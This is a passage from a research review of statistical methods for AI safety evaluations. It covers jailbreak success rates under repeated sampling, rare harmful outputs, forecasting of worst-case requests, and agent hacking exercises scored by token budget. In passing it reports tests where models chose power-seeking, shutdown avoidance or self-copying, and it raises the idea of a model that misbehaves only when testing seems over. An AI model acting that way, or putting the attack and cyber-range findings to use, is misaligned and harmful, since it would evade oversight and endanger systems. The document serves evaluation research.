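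The earlier study had attributed the high rate to varying the model's sampling settings. Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment with 49 answers to every request at each of 49 settings. ASR for a single answer stayed at about 20% except at the highest temperatures, while ASR for the best of 49 rose steadily with temperature. Higher temperatures made some requests less likely to succeed and raised the chances of others from almost zero to slightly higher. These changes cancel out in the single-answer average, but over 49 attempts the increases affect ASR far more than the decreases.

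They recommend plain resampling as the baseline that any new attack should beat. On another Llama 2 model, sampling 50 answers to each unmodified request at a high temperature gave an ASR of 83%. The best of 17 published attacks had reached 88% with a similar number of attempts, and many of the others had stayed below 60%. The comparison is rough because the scorers were not identical. Many of the requests in that set were fairly innocent, such as a question about using adult dating apps, so it is hard to tell how much danger any rate measured on it indicates.

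Evaluators can compare results from different numbers of attempts if they record the successes and attempts for each request. The group-counting formula for pass@k can use a result from 392 attempts to estimate what it would have been with one or ten, and SABER can use a result from fewer attempts to estimate what it would be with more. A published average alone is not enough for either calculation. Attacks matched on the number of attempts can still differ in compute, since an attempt with a heavily refined prompt may use hundreds of times as much as a plain one. Beyer and colleagues therefore also compare attacks at equal compute.

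### Does a successful attack work twice?

A further objection is that a success on the 5,000th attempt may be a fluke. Prompts that work once usually do not work every time. Hughes and colleagues sent each altered request that had produced a harmful answer 100 more times. Text requests worked again in about 30% of attempts on average, ranging from 15% on Gemini 1.5 Pro to 46% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The average was 25% for images and 15% for audio.

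Still, 46% is far above the 0.6% success rate of single unaltered requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Biroli's measurements suggest that this is because a long search finds more effective prompts, as well as allowing more chances for a lucky answer. Some altered versions of a request are consistently more effective than others, and a simple reading of the model's internal state, taken before it starts to answer, accounted for 69% of the variation between them.

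Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), of Qualcomm, propose a stricter count in which an attack succeeds only if ten checks in a row find harm. This lowered ASR by 12 to 24 percentage points across four attack methods and five models, without changing the ranking of the methods. The drop disappeared when they set the scorer's temperature to 0, so it came from inconsistent scoring, not from models refusing a repeated request. At least some comparisons used only ten requests, so one changed verdict moved the rate by ten points.

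How much repeatability matters depends on the harm. Someone who wants dangerous instructions needs to receive them only once, and an agent that runs a malicious program once may already have given the attacker control of the computer, so ASR@N is the relevant measure in these cases. A criminal who wants to build a service on a jailbroken model needs the same prompt to keep working, so the success rate when that prompt is resent is more informative. The formulas also assume that nobody intervenes between attempts. If a provider blocks an account after 20 refusals, the attacker is limited to ASR@20 on that account, and their total number of tries depends on how easily they can open new accounts.

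## Estimating harmful answers too rare to see in a few samples

People can also get harmful answers by repeating an undisguised request. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five small open models 313 plainly worded harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public test set. For each request, they took one answer at temperature 0 and then 10,000 at temperature 1. A scoring model rated each answer from 0 to 1, and they counted answers rated 0.75 or higher as harmful.

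| Model | Requests answered harmfully in a single attempt | Requests answered harmfully at least once in 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The number of attempts also changed which model looked safer. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B tied on single answers. In the repeated test, Llama at first gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen, but after about 1,000 attempts per request, Llama had given harmful answers to more requests.

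The two columns differ in temperature as well as in the number of attempts, so the table may overstate the effect of repetition alone. Scorer errors are a bigger concern. If a scorer wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, then over 10,000 attempts it will flag 63% of requests at least once, even if the model never gives a harmful answer. The Olmo results suggest that this scorer errs less often. For 82% of the requests, it flagged none of the 10,000 answers, which implies a false-alarm rate of at most about 2 in 100,000 on that model. At the same rate, false alarms would explain no more than 18 of Llama-3.1-8B's 74 percentage points, although the scorer may err more often on partly compliant answers than on clear refusals.

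### Three answers or a hundred

Safety benchmarks often take one to three answers per prompt. Broadwater compared this practice with deeper sampling, using four models and about 90 prompts from 18 risk categories. The shallow test took three answers per prompt at temperature 0. The deep test took 100 at temperature 0, 50 at 0.5 and 20 at 0.8. On the shallow test, Gemma 3N E4B scored 0.978 out of 1 and GPT-OSS-20B scored 0.989. In the deep test at temperature 0, 19.5% of Gemma's answers and 7.8% of GPT-OSS's failed.

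Only 5.4% of Gemma's answers and 1.3% of GPT-OSS's were harmful. The other failures were gibberish or non-refusals (answers that sidestep a harmful request without explicitly refusing it). Gemma failed about 4 times as often as GPT-OSS if only harmful answers count, 11 times as often if non-refusals count too, and 2.5 times as often if all three count.

Repeated sampling cannot be the main cause of the gap between the high scores and the failure rates. The average failure rate over three answers per prompt has the same expected value as the average over 100, and the extra answers only make it less noisy. The marking scheme doesn't explain the gap either. The shallow test gave half marks for non-refusals, and the same marking would give Gemma about 0.88 and GPT-OSS about 0.92 on the deep results. Something besides the number of answers must have differed between the two tests.

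A companion paper, *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026), supports this reading. It used the same method and models on about 225 prompts, and three answers per prompt were enough to show an average failure rate of 14.4%. One model failed 31.9% of the time, and the other three failed between 7% and 11% of the time.

Shallow tests are much worse at showing which prompts are unreliable. In the companion paper, 81.7% of prompt-model pairs showed no failure in three answers. A prompt that fails 5% of the time has an 86% chance of showing no failure in three answers, but only a 0.6% chance in 100. Broadwater found that estimates settled down after 20 to 50 answers per prompt. By Broadwater's calculation, going from three answers to 50 on 225 prompts raises the cost per model from about $0.06 to only $0.95, including scoring.

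### What a clean record proves

Suppose an evaluator makes n independent attempts and sees no failures. The per-attempt probability p may still be above zero, and the usual way to limit it is to ask how large p could be before a clean record became implausible. With the conventional 5% threshold, the limit is the value of p for which

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the 95% upper bound on p is about 3/n. If the true probability were higher than this bound, a clean record would have less than a 5% chance.

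If 3,000 attempts produce no harmful answers, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1 in 1,000. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but the test can't show that. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes 3 million attempts without a harmful answer, which cost $30,000 at one cent each. Lowering it to one in a billion takes 3 billion attempts and $30 million. The difference would matter to a company whose models answer billions of requests a day, because a failure rate of one in a million would still produce thousands of harmful answers daily.

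The bound applies only to whatever the evaluator sampled. If all 3,000 attempts use the same request, it limits the failure rate for that request only. If they use 3,000 different requests drawn at random from real traffic, it limits the average failure rate over that traffic. Even if one request in 2,000 produced a harmful answer every time, the test would have a 22% chance of including none of those requests. If the outcomes of different attempts are correlated, the bound is too low.

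If the probability of a harmful answer is below about 1/n, sampling n answers gives almost no information about how small it is. As Wu and Hilton (2024) point out in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, the observed rate will nearly always be zero, whether the true probability is 10^(−10) or 10^(−20). Estimating such probabilities requires another source of information.

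### Sampling from a model altered to fail

Importance sampling, an old statistical technique, gets that information from a second model that fails more often. The evaluator alters the original model to make harmful answers more likely, samples answers from the altered version, and then corrects for the alteration. The procedure has four steps:

1. Sample k answers from the altered model.
2. Have the scorer mark each answer x as harmful, h(x) = 1, or not, h(x) = 0.
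3. For each harmful answer, calculate its probability under the original model, p(x), and under the altered model, q(x). Each is the product of the probabilities of all the answer's tokens. The ratio p(x)/q(x) is the answer's weight.
4. Add up the weights of the harmful answers and divide by k.

As a formula, the estimate is

(1/k) × Σ h(x) × p(x)/q(x)

where the sum runs over the k sampled answers. It is correct on average because the altered model produces each answer x with probability q(x), which cancels the q(x) in the weight. What remains is the sum of p(x) over all harmful answers, and that is the probability to be estimated.

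Suppose a request has only two possible harmful answers. The original model gives answer A with probability 0.00006 and answer B with probability 0.00004, so the true chance of harm is 1 in 10,000. The altered model gives A 30% of the time and B 10% of the time. The weights are 0.00006/0.3 = 0.0002 for A and 0.00004/0.1 = 0.0004 for B. A sample of 1,000 answers from the altered model would contain about 300 of A and 100 of B. Their weights add up to 0.06 + 0.04 = 0.1, and dividing by 1,000 gives 0.0001, the true chance of harm. With 1,000 answers from the original model, the evaluator would have a 90% chance of seeing no harmful answers.

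Angell and colleagues altered models to refuse less often by adjusting the numbers they compute internally. A model altered too strongly no longer resembles the original, and the weights become erratic. They therefore blended the altered model's token probabilities with the original's, and in some versions switched back to the original after the first few tokens. After the switch, both models assign the same probability to every token, so the weight stops changing. They used a tenth of the requests to choose the best combination of settings.

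With 1,000 answers per request, the estimates mostly agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary answers. The group reports that the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples overall, and that 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000. It also worked for two faults that occur with harmless requests, inventing facts and flattering the user. It helped more with flattery, the rarer of the two.

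These checks leave out the cases where the method would be most useful. The comparison excluded every request where none of the 10,000 ordinary answers was harmful, because there was nothing to compare with. For one request to Phi-4, the method estimated the probability of a harmful answer at 5 in a trillion, which no feasible amount of direct sampling could confirm.

The estimate can also be far off when the altered model gives one of the harmful answers less often than the original does. Suppose the request in the example has a third harmful answer, C, which the original model gives once in 10,000 attempts and the altered model once in 100,000. The true chance of harm is now 2 in 10,000, and C has a weight of 10. In 99% of experiments with 1,000 answers, C never appears and the estimate is about 1 in 10,000, half the true value. In nearly all the others, C appears once and adds 10/1,000,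 which makes the estimate about fifty times too high. The average over all experiments is still correct, but an evaluator who runs just one will probably get an estimate that is too low, with no sign that anything is missing.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) address this problem in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* by training the altered model. The training pushes it towards the rare event and eases off when the weights become unstable. It needs no examples of the failure, which are hard to collect when the failure is very rare. They tested the method on more than 300 events with known probabilities, some as low as one in a billion. For one family of events, defined by whether certain tokens appear in the output, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as direct sampling when the probability was below 1 in 10 million, even with training included.

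The saving is much larger than the one Angell and colleagues report, partly because direct sampling does so badly on events this rare. Individual estimates were still rough. On GPT-2, a small model from 2019, the 95th-percentile error for these events averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 16. That may be accurate enough for a company deciding whether a failure will occur once a year or once a day. But the events were artificial, chosen because their true probabilities could be established, and the larger of the two models had only 2.6 billion parameters.

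Both methods require access to the model's weights, so outsiders can't use them on a commercial system unless the developer cooperates. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model and periodically shift effort towards the partial answers that seem most likely to end in the rare event. This removes the risk of a mismatch between the original model and an altered one, but the evaluator needs some way to tell which partial answers those are.

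### Forecasting from the worst requests in a test set

Importance sampling estimates the risk from one request. A deployed model receives many different requests, and most of the danger may come from a few that no test set contains. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict how dangerous the worst of these requests will be. Their forecast describes how risk changes as the number of different requests grows, whereas the power laws for attack success describe repeated attempts at a fixed set of requests.

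The evaluator first estimates the per-attempt probability of the harmful behaviour for each of, say, 1,000 test requests. Q(n) is the probability that only one request in n exceeds. The worst 1% of requests have probabilities above Q(100), and the highest probability among 100,000 requests is roughly Q(100,000). With 1,000 test requests, the evaluator can estimate Q(n) up to about n = 1,000, and the forecast extends these estimates to larger n.

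Jones and colleagues convert each probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises. They then assume that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of requests above a given score falls along a straight line. If the line has slope a (a negative number) and intercept b, the score that one request in n exceeds satisfies

log(1/n) = a × ψ(n) + b, so ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a

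They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test set. Converting the scores back into probabilities gives a simpler form of the same relationship:

−log Q(n) = C × n^(−c)

where c = −1/a and C = e^(b/a).

Suppose the worst request in 100 produces harm once in a million attempts, and the worst in 1,000 does so once in 10,000. Using base-10 logs, −log Q falls from 6 to 4, so each tenfold increase in requests multiplies it by two thirds. The worst request in 10,000 should then have a value of 2.67, or harm once in about 460 attempts, and the worst in 100,000 should have a value of 1.78, or once in about 60. The forecast is therefore that some user will find a request that produces harm regularly, even though no request in the test did so more than once in 10,000 attempts.

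The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics used to predict the height of rare floods. For a wide class of distributions, the largest of many random values follows one of three standard patterns. Jones and colleagues assume it follows the Gumbel distribution, and justify the choice by analogy with how models improve during training. If the true pattern is one of the other two, the forecasts will become less accurate as n grows.

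In their main test, the researchers generated 100,000 requests for each of 19 pieces of dangerous chemical or biological information. They used 100 to 1,000 of these to forecast the worst among 10,000 to 90,000 others, for two Claude models and their base models. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), so some of the other forecasts must have been very far off. Fitting a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten gave an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 250).

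A forecast that is too low gives false comfort. The line-fitting forecasts were too low 34% of the time, and the bell-curve forecasts 72% of the time. Larger test sets improved the line-fitting forecasts but hardly changed the bell-curve ones. With 1,000 test requests instead of 100, the average error of the line-fitting forecasts fell by about 0.7 orders of magnitude.

Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, because a developer can calculate that without sampling any answers. The same information in different words did not count. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled 100 to 500 answers to each of 10,000 requests and checked them for a key term. When no request in the test set had produced the term in half its answers, the method correctly predicted 75% of the time whether a request in the larger set would do so.

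The researchers also forecast behaviour that no user was trying to provoke. They wrote 100,000 sets of background instructions, like those used to set up a model as a sales or medical assistant, and gave the model multiple-choice questions in which one option was to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 5 percentage points on average. The error rose to 14 points when no instructions in the test set had made the bad option the more likely one, which is when a developer would most want a forecast. A model's multiple-choice answers may also be a poor guide to what it does when it can act.

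All the forecasts assume that future requests resemble those in the test set. Angell and colleagues found that even small changes in wording matter. They had another model, Grok-3, write 25 rewordings of each request, without asking it to make them more effective. On a subset of 100 requests, 100 attempts with the original wording got at least one harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B for 11% of the requests. The figure was 61% with the wording that importance sampling had picked as the riskiest. For Phi-4, it rose from 5% to 31%. A developer who tests only one wording of each request could therefore underestimate the risk by orders of magnitude, and the resulting forecast would be too low as well.

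Angell and colleagues then used their estimates for 30% of the rewordings to predict the worst case among the other 70%, with good results. Because they split the rewordings at random, versions of the same request were in both groups, which makes the task easier than predicting new requests. They also used the observed distribution of probabilities without extending it, so their method can't predict a request worse than every one already tested. The line fitted by Jones and colleagues can, but it relies on the Gumbel assumption.

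Jones and colleagues did not study changes in the kind of request, and their forecasts covered at most about 1,000 times as many requests as their test sets. Forecasting from 1,000 test requests to a billion real ones would mean extrapolating by a factor of a million. They suggest updating the forecasts with real traffic after release. This would catch some changes in what people ask, but an attacker who adapts to the model could still send requests unlike any seen before.

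### When the rare thing is the input

Some failures always occur on certain inputs, but those inputs are very rare, and repeating one request doesn't help find them. Wu and Hilton, at the Alignment Research Center, studied this problem in small language models with one, two or four layers. They fed the models random strings of tokens at temperature 0 and asked how often each model's next token would be a particular rare one. They established the true probabilities, between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, by running about 4 billion strings for each combination of model and string type. They then limited each estimation method to computing power equivalent to about 65,000 runs.

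Two of the methods apply importance sampling to the inputs, searching for strings that trigger the token and weighting them by how likely they are. A third method instead records the model's internal activations on ordinary strings, splits each record into two parts, and treats the parts as independent. It then combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,000 real records into about 4 billion artificial ones. The estimate is the share of these that would produce the rare token.

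The search methods were the most accurate, but Wu and Hilton argue for also developing the other approach. If a model's output were a cryptographic hash (a scrambled code computed from the input), we couldn't find an input that gave a chosen output, but we could still estimate that output's probability by treating the output as random. A model that misbehaves only when its input contains a subtle sign that testing is over might be similarly hard to catch by searching.

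Their ranking depends on adjusting each method's estimates using the known true probabilities, which a real evaluator would not have. They made this adjustment partly because many estimates were exactly zero. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) repeated the comparison with a measure that can handle zeros. The search methods often found no trigger for the rarest tokens and so returned zero. The method based on splitting activations avoided this but gave estimates that were too high, especially for the rarest tokens. The paper's new method was less biased, but the activation-splitting method still scored better when the measure penalised underestimates heavily. An evaluator might reasonably prefer a method that overestimates the probability when the failure would be catastrophic.

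All of these methods require access to the model's internals, but the one in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) needs only its answers. It starts with random prompts, keeps those with the most severe results, explores variations on them, and repeats the process. If three rounds each keep the worst tenth, results as severe as those that remain have a probability of about 1 in 1,000. With as few as 200 prompts, the group estimated how often models, including the commercial models GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produce extremely long answers.

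This works because length is a matter of degree, so each round shows which prompts are getting closer. There is no such guidance when the target is a harmful act that either happens or doesn't. The prompts are also strings assembled from another model's vocabulary and hardly resemble what people type. Eshra and colleagues therefore present their figures as a way to compare models under fixed conditions, not as estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in use.

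### Long agent runs

Angell and colleagues tested single answers from models that do not reason at length before replying, and Wu and Hilton tested single tokens. None of these experiments involved an agent working for hours, but in principle importance sampling extends to agents with little change. A given command has the same chance of returning a given result whichever model issued it, so those probabilities cancel and the weight depends only on the tokens that the model itself writes.

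Long outputs can make this estimate unreliable because the weight is the product of one ratio per token, and small differences between the models compound. If the altered model's probabilities differ from the original's by 1% in the same direction at each token, the weight changes by a factor of about 21,000 over 1,000 tokens. A 0.01% difference has a similar effect over 100,000 tokens. In practice the differences partly cancel, but weights can still vary so much that one or two runs determine the whole estimate. Switching back to the original model early on prevents this, though it helps only if the first few tokens largely determine whether the failure will happen. That may be true of a refusal, but it is much less likely for a failure such as an agent deleting a database in its third hour of work.

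Forecasting from the worst cases doesn't require access to the model's weights, but it does require a probability of failure for each test case, which an evaluator has to estimate by running the case many times. Running 1,000 agent tasks 100 times each would cost $100,000 at $1 a run, and that would still be too few runs to measure the rarest failures.

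## Agent scores as a function of the compute budget

A test that ends after one hour will miss any failure or success that would come in an agent's third hour of work. Evaluators have measured the missed successes in some detail. When an agent reaches its token budget, the harness stops it, the scorer finds no finished answer, and the attempt counts as a failure, even if the agent was one command away from the solution.

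Agents use many more tokens than they output, because the harness normally resends the whole history of the attempt to the model at each step, and a total-token budget counts all of it. An agent with 100,000 tokens of history therefore uses a million tokens in ten steps. Lowering the budget first rules out the tasks that need the most tokens. If an agent needs 200,000, 2 million and 20 million tokens to solve three tasks, it solves two of them with a budget of 10 million and only one with a budget of 1 million.

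A capability curve plots an agent's success rate against the compute it is allowed. Instead of testing each budget separately, the evaluator can run every attempt at the largest budget and record how many tokens the agent had used when it first reached a correct answer. If three out of five attempts succeed, after 0.8, 3 and 12 million tokens, the success rate is 20% for a budget of 1 million tokens, 40% for 10 million and 60% for 20 million. This assumes that the agent would have worked the same way under a tighter limit. If the curve is still rising at the largest budget, the final score is a lower bound on what the model can do.

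### Ten short attempts or one long one

Suppose a task takes at least 3 million tokens and the evaluator has a budget of 10 million. Ten attempts of 1 million tokens each will all fail, as would any larger number of attempts of that length. After 3,000 such failures, the 3/n rule would put the per-attempt probability of success below 1 in 1,000, but that bound would apply only to attempts that stop at 1 million tokens.

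An agent with a budget of 10 million tokens can make one long attempt or three attempts of about 3.3 million tokens each. The short attempts leave little room for mistakes, while the long one leaves room for several. If each short attempt has a 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8^3, or 49%. The long attempt might succeed 70% of the time if the agent notices its mistakes and recovers. If an early misreading of the task tends to ruin everything that follows, the long attempt might succeed only 30% of the time, and three short attempts would be the better use of the budget.

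### Hacking exercises with 50 million tokens

Until late 2025, larger budgets seldom changed the results of security tests. Agents lost track of what they had done or failed to recover from errors, and extra tokens mostly added cost. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, worked with Irregular to see whether this was still true. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, reports tests in which both organisations gave models much larger budgets on their private hacking exercises. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 steps. To keep such long attempts going, AISI used compaction, in which software replaces the older part of an agent's history with a summary when it grows too long for the model to read at once.

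The newer models benefited from budgets 10 to 50 times the usual size. Raising the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens let agents solve about an additional 8% of AISI's tasks. The success rate grew roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points.

AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million. That is 25 percentage points over 4.6 doublings, or about 5.4 points per doubling. At that rate, the next 5.4 points would take another 50 million tokens per attempt, and the 5.4 after that another 100 million. A model near a danger threshold could therefore cross it through a larger budget alone, but testing for this takes more and more tokens. The samples were large enough to show that success rises with budget, but too small to estimate the success rate at any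 one budget precisely.

### Attacks on simulated networks

A cyber range is a simulated computer network in which an agent tries to carry out an attack from start to finish. In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, Folkerts, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on two ranges, a corporate network that takes 32 steps to break and an industrial control system that takes seven. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%. The gains showed no sign of levelling off and required no special skill from the operator.

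Newer models also got further on the same budget. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o, released in 2024, completed an average of 1.7 steps of the corporate attack, while Claude Opus 4.6 completed 9.8. The best single attempt reached step 22, which covers about 6 of the 14 hours the group estimated a human expert would need. On the industrial system, even the most recent models averaged fewer than 1.5 steps.

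These were the results as of February 2026. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview has since become the first model to complete both ranges. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (July 2026) estimates that the corporate range takes a human about 20 hours and reports that no model completed it on a budget below 30 million tokens. A test with a 10-million-token limit would therefore have recorded every model as incapable of the full attack.

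The ranges have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so an agent loses nothing by continuing for another 50 million tokens. On a defended network, a longer attack would give defenders more time to notice it, so the curve might flatten much sooner.

### Beyond computer security

McFadyen and colleagues, most of them at AISI, applied the same approach to five public benchmarks. They tested three generations of models from Anthropic (Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three from OpenAI (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4). Each model made ten attempts at every task. In five attempts, the agent was told whether each answer it submitted was right. In the other five, it was told only that its answer had been saved. The agent could submit up to 999 wrong answers per attempt. The group also reused AISI's data on the corporate range and on 71 hacking exercises, which brought the number of models to 12.

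The fourth column of the table gives the gain over the largest budget in common use. The last two columns compare one attempt that uses the whole tested budget with ten attempts that each use a tenth of it.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Tested budget (tokens) | Gain (points) | One long attempt | At least one of ten short attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 65.7% | 72.0% |
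| SWE-Bench Pro (software bugs and features) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 67.3% | 70.1% |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 62.5% | 65.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 50.1% | 78.4% |

AISI's July summary reports that performance on the two software benchmarks rose by about 25% between 1 million and 10 million tokens. The gains in the table are much smaller because they are measured from a higher starting budget. Some published tests of these benchmarks already allow 7 million tokens or more, and most of the improvement comes below that level. Others stop before 1 million, so their scores miss most of it.

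Every model's score on HealthBench levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. AISI suggests that extra compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code or testing an exploit, and helps little when feedback is weak or absent. Results on Humanity's Last Exam partly support this. The models had no tools on that benchmark either, but the larger budget raised their scores by 15.5 points when they were told whether each answer was right, and by 8.3 points when they weren't. Users who don't know the answer can seldom give this feedback, so the 8.3-point gain is closer to ordinary use.

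McFadyen and colleagues counted an attempt as a success if any of its submissions was correct, so a curve can never fall as the budget grows. When they counted only the first or only the last submission, success rates dropped on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

The other choice was a rule that ended an attempt once a judging model found three submissions in a row equivalent. On FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro, this rule ended at least 92% of the unsolved attempts, and few ran out of tokens. A higher token limit could not have helped the attempts that the rule ended, so the curves on these benchmarks are flat partly because the agents kept submitting equivalent answers in this harness. The same models might have scored higher in a different one. On TerminalBench, by contrast, 39%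 of the failed attempts with feedback had used up their whole budget.

The group classed a curve as still rising if its slope over the last doubling of the budget was at least one point per tenfold increase in budget. By that measure, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens, and all ten models tested on the hacking exercises were still improving at 50 million. The threshold is low, since a gain of 0.3 points from the last doubling is enough to meet it.

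Splitting the budget into ten attempts helped on every benchmark, but on three of them only near the top of the tested range. One long attempt was better on SWE-Bench Pro until the total reached at least 23 million tokens, and on FrontierMath until at least 9 million. On Humanity's Last Exam, ten attempts were already better at about 219,000 tokens, because each question takes little work. Newer models gained less from splitting. The three newest did better on FrontierMath with one long attempt, although that result rests on only 12 problems. This difference between models may also explain why longer attempts hardly helped the small model that Wang and colleagues tested.

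On all six benchmarks in this part of the analysis (the five in the table and the hacking exercises), newer models succeeded at least twice on more tasks than older models did. They also solved tasks more consistently on every benchmark except HealthBench, but used fewer tokens per solution on only four. These are averages, and according to AISI, newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark. A company that relies on an agent for one job therefore can't assume that an upgraded model will do that job better.

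Readers often cannot tell what compute budget produced a published score. McFadyen and colleagues examined 61 sources, including developers' reports and public leaderboards, and found that 69% gave no token budget, 77% gave no time limit and 56% did not say how many attempts the model made at each task.

### Human time and tokens

If tasks that take people longer also take agents more tokens, an evaluator can estimate in advance which tasks agents won't be able to finish within a budget. AISI looked for this link in 78 of its hacking exercises and 211 software tasks from METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do. For each task, it compared the fewest tokens used in any successful attempt with the time a skilled person would need.

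The number of tokens an agent uses on a task rises with the time the task takes a human, following a power law with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0. AISI does not specify which quantity the exponent applies to. As a rough guide, an agent uses thousands of tokens on a one-minute task, millions on an hour-long task, and billions on a week's work. Tokens appear to grow faster than human time, since an hour is 60 times as long as a minute but a million is 1,000 times a thousand. That would fit an exponent applied to tokens.

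Counting only the success that used the fewest tokens is meant to separate the work a task requires from the tokens an agent wastes. But agents solve short tasks many times and long ones rarely, and the lowest token count among 50 successes will usually be lower than the lowest among two. Part of the rise in token use with task length may therefore come from having fewer successes to choose from. Tasks that no agent solved within its budget are left out, and these probably include some that need the most tokens. AISI also notes wide variation around the trend and has tested it only in security and software.

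### Time horizons under different budgets

A time horizon expresses an agent's ability as the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured in human working time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the standard method. METR estimates how long each task takes an expert, usually by paying skilled people to do it, and has the agent make six attempts at each task. It then fits a logistic curve, in which the chance of success falls smoothly as tasks get longer. In terms of human time t, the curve can be written as

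p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where h is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time (the 50% horizon) and b is how steeply success falls. Setting p to 0.8 gives an 80% horizon of h × 4^(−1/b). If b is 1 and the 50% horizon is eight hours, the 80% horizon is two hours.

This fit counts attempts that run out of tokens as failures. Most of these are attempts at long tasks, so they pull down the right-hand side of the curve and shorten the horizon. METR checks after each evaluation whether the agent had enough tokens and whether it cheated. AISI instead calculates a horizon for each budget, using a "penalised-logistic fit to token-censored success rates". This presumably means that an attempt counts as a success at a given budget only if the agent had finished by then, so one set of long attempts yields horizons for all the smaller budgets. The penalty discourages extreme curves, which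 an ordinary fit can produce when an agent solves every task below a certain length and none above it. If every attempt had stopped at 2.5 million tokens, estimating the results at larger budgets would require assuming how the curve continues.

For the most capable models AISI tested, increasing the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raised the estimated 80% horizon on hacking exercises from about 2 hours to about 14. If b is 1 at both budgets, the agent's success rate on a 14-hour task rises from 36% to 80%.

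The budget also changes how fast the field seems to progress. For models released in the year before the July study, the trend in horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. The Decoder reports the same result as doubling times of 40 to 50 days at the larger budget and 67 to 91 days at the smaller. Over a year, a doubling time of 80 days multiplies the horizon by about 24, and one of 45 days by nearly 280. The trend is steeper at the larger budget because newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones do.

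Horizons of many hours are uncertain for other reasons too. METR warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on the tasks it was then using. When it announced those tasks, METR (2026) had reported that it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and had estimated the times for the rest. In METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that the abilities that matter for AI research and development are also getting harder to measure.

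Errors in the human times seem to affect the horizons more than the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3, while doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation. But those variations concerned the human times, and AISI's results suggest that the token budget can change the doubling time much more.

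The fitted curve may also have the wrong shape. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped the assumption that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, and found that it hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. AISI reports that one model's horizon rose from 40 minutes to 4 hours when its budget grew from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens. That increase lies entirely above the flat region, so the flat region does not make it less impressive.

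### What a long attempt costs

Long attempts cost less than one might expect from their token counts. In the March study, attempts with AISI's 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and at most $60. Irregular's 1,000-step attempts cost from under $1 on easy exercises to nearly $100 on a few hard ones.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, reports that a 100-million-token attempt at a cyber range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6. Using developers' advertised prices, it estimates $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, two Chinese models that anyone can download. AISI usually makes ten attempts, which would cost about $850 with Opus. A single attempt of a billion tokens would cost the same at that rate. One recent model used that many tokens to rebuild a piece of software in a test by the research group Epoch AI.

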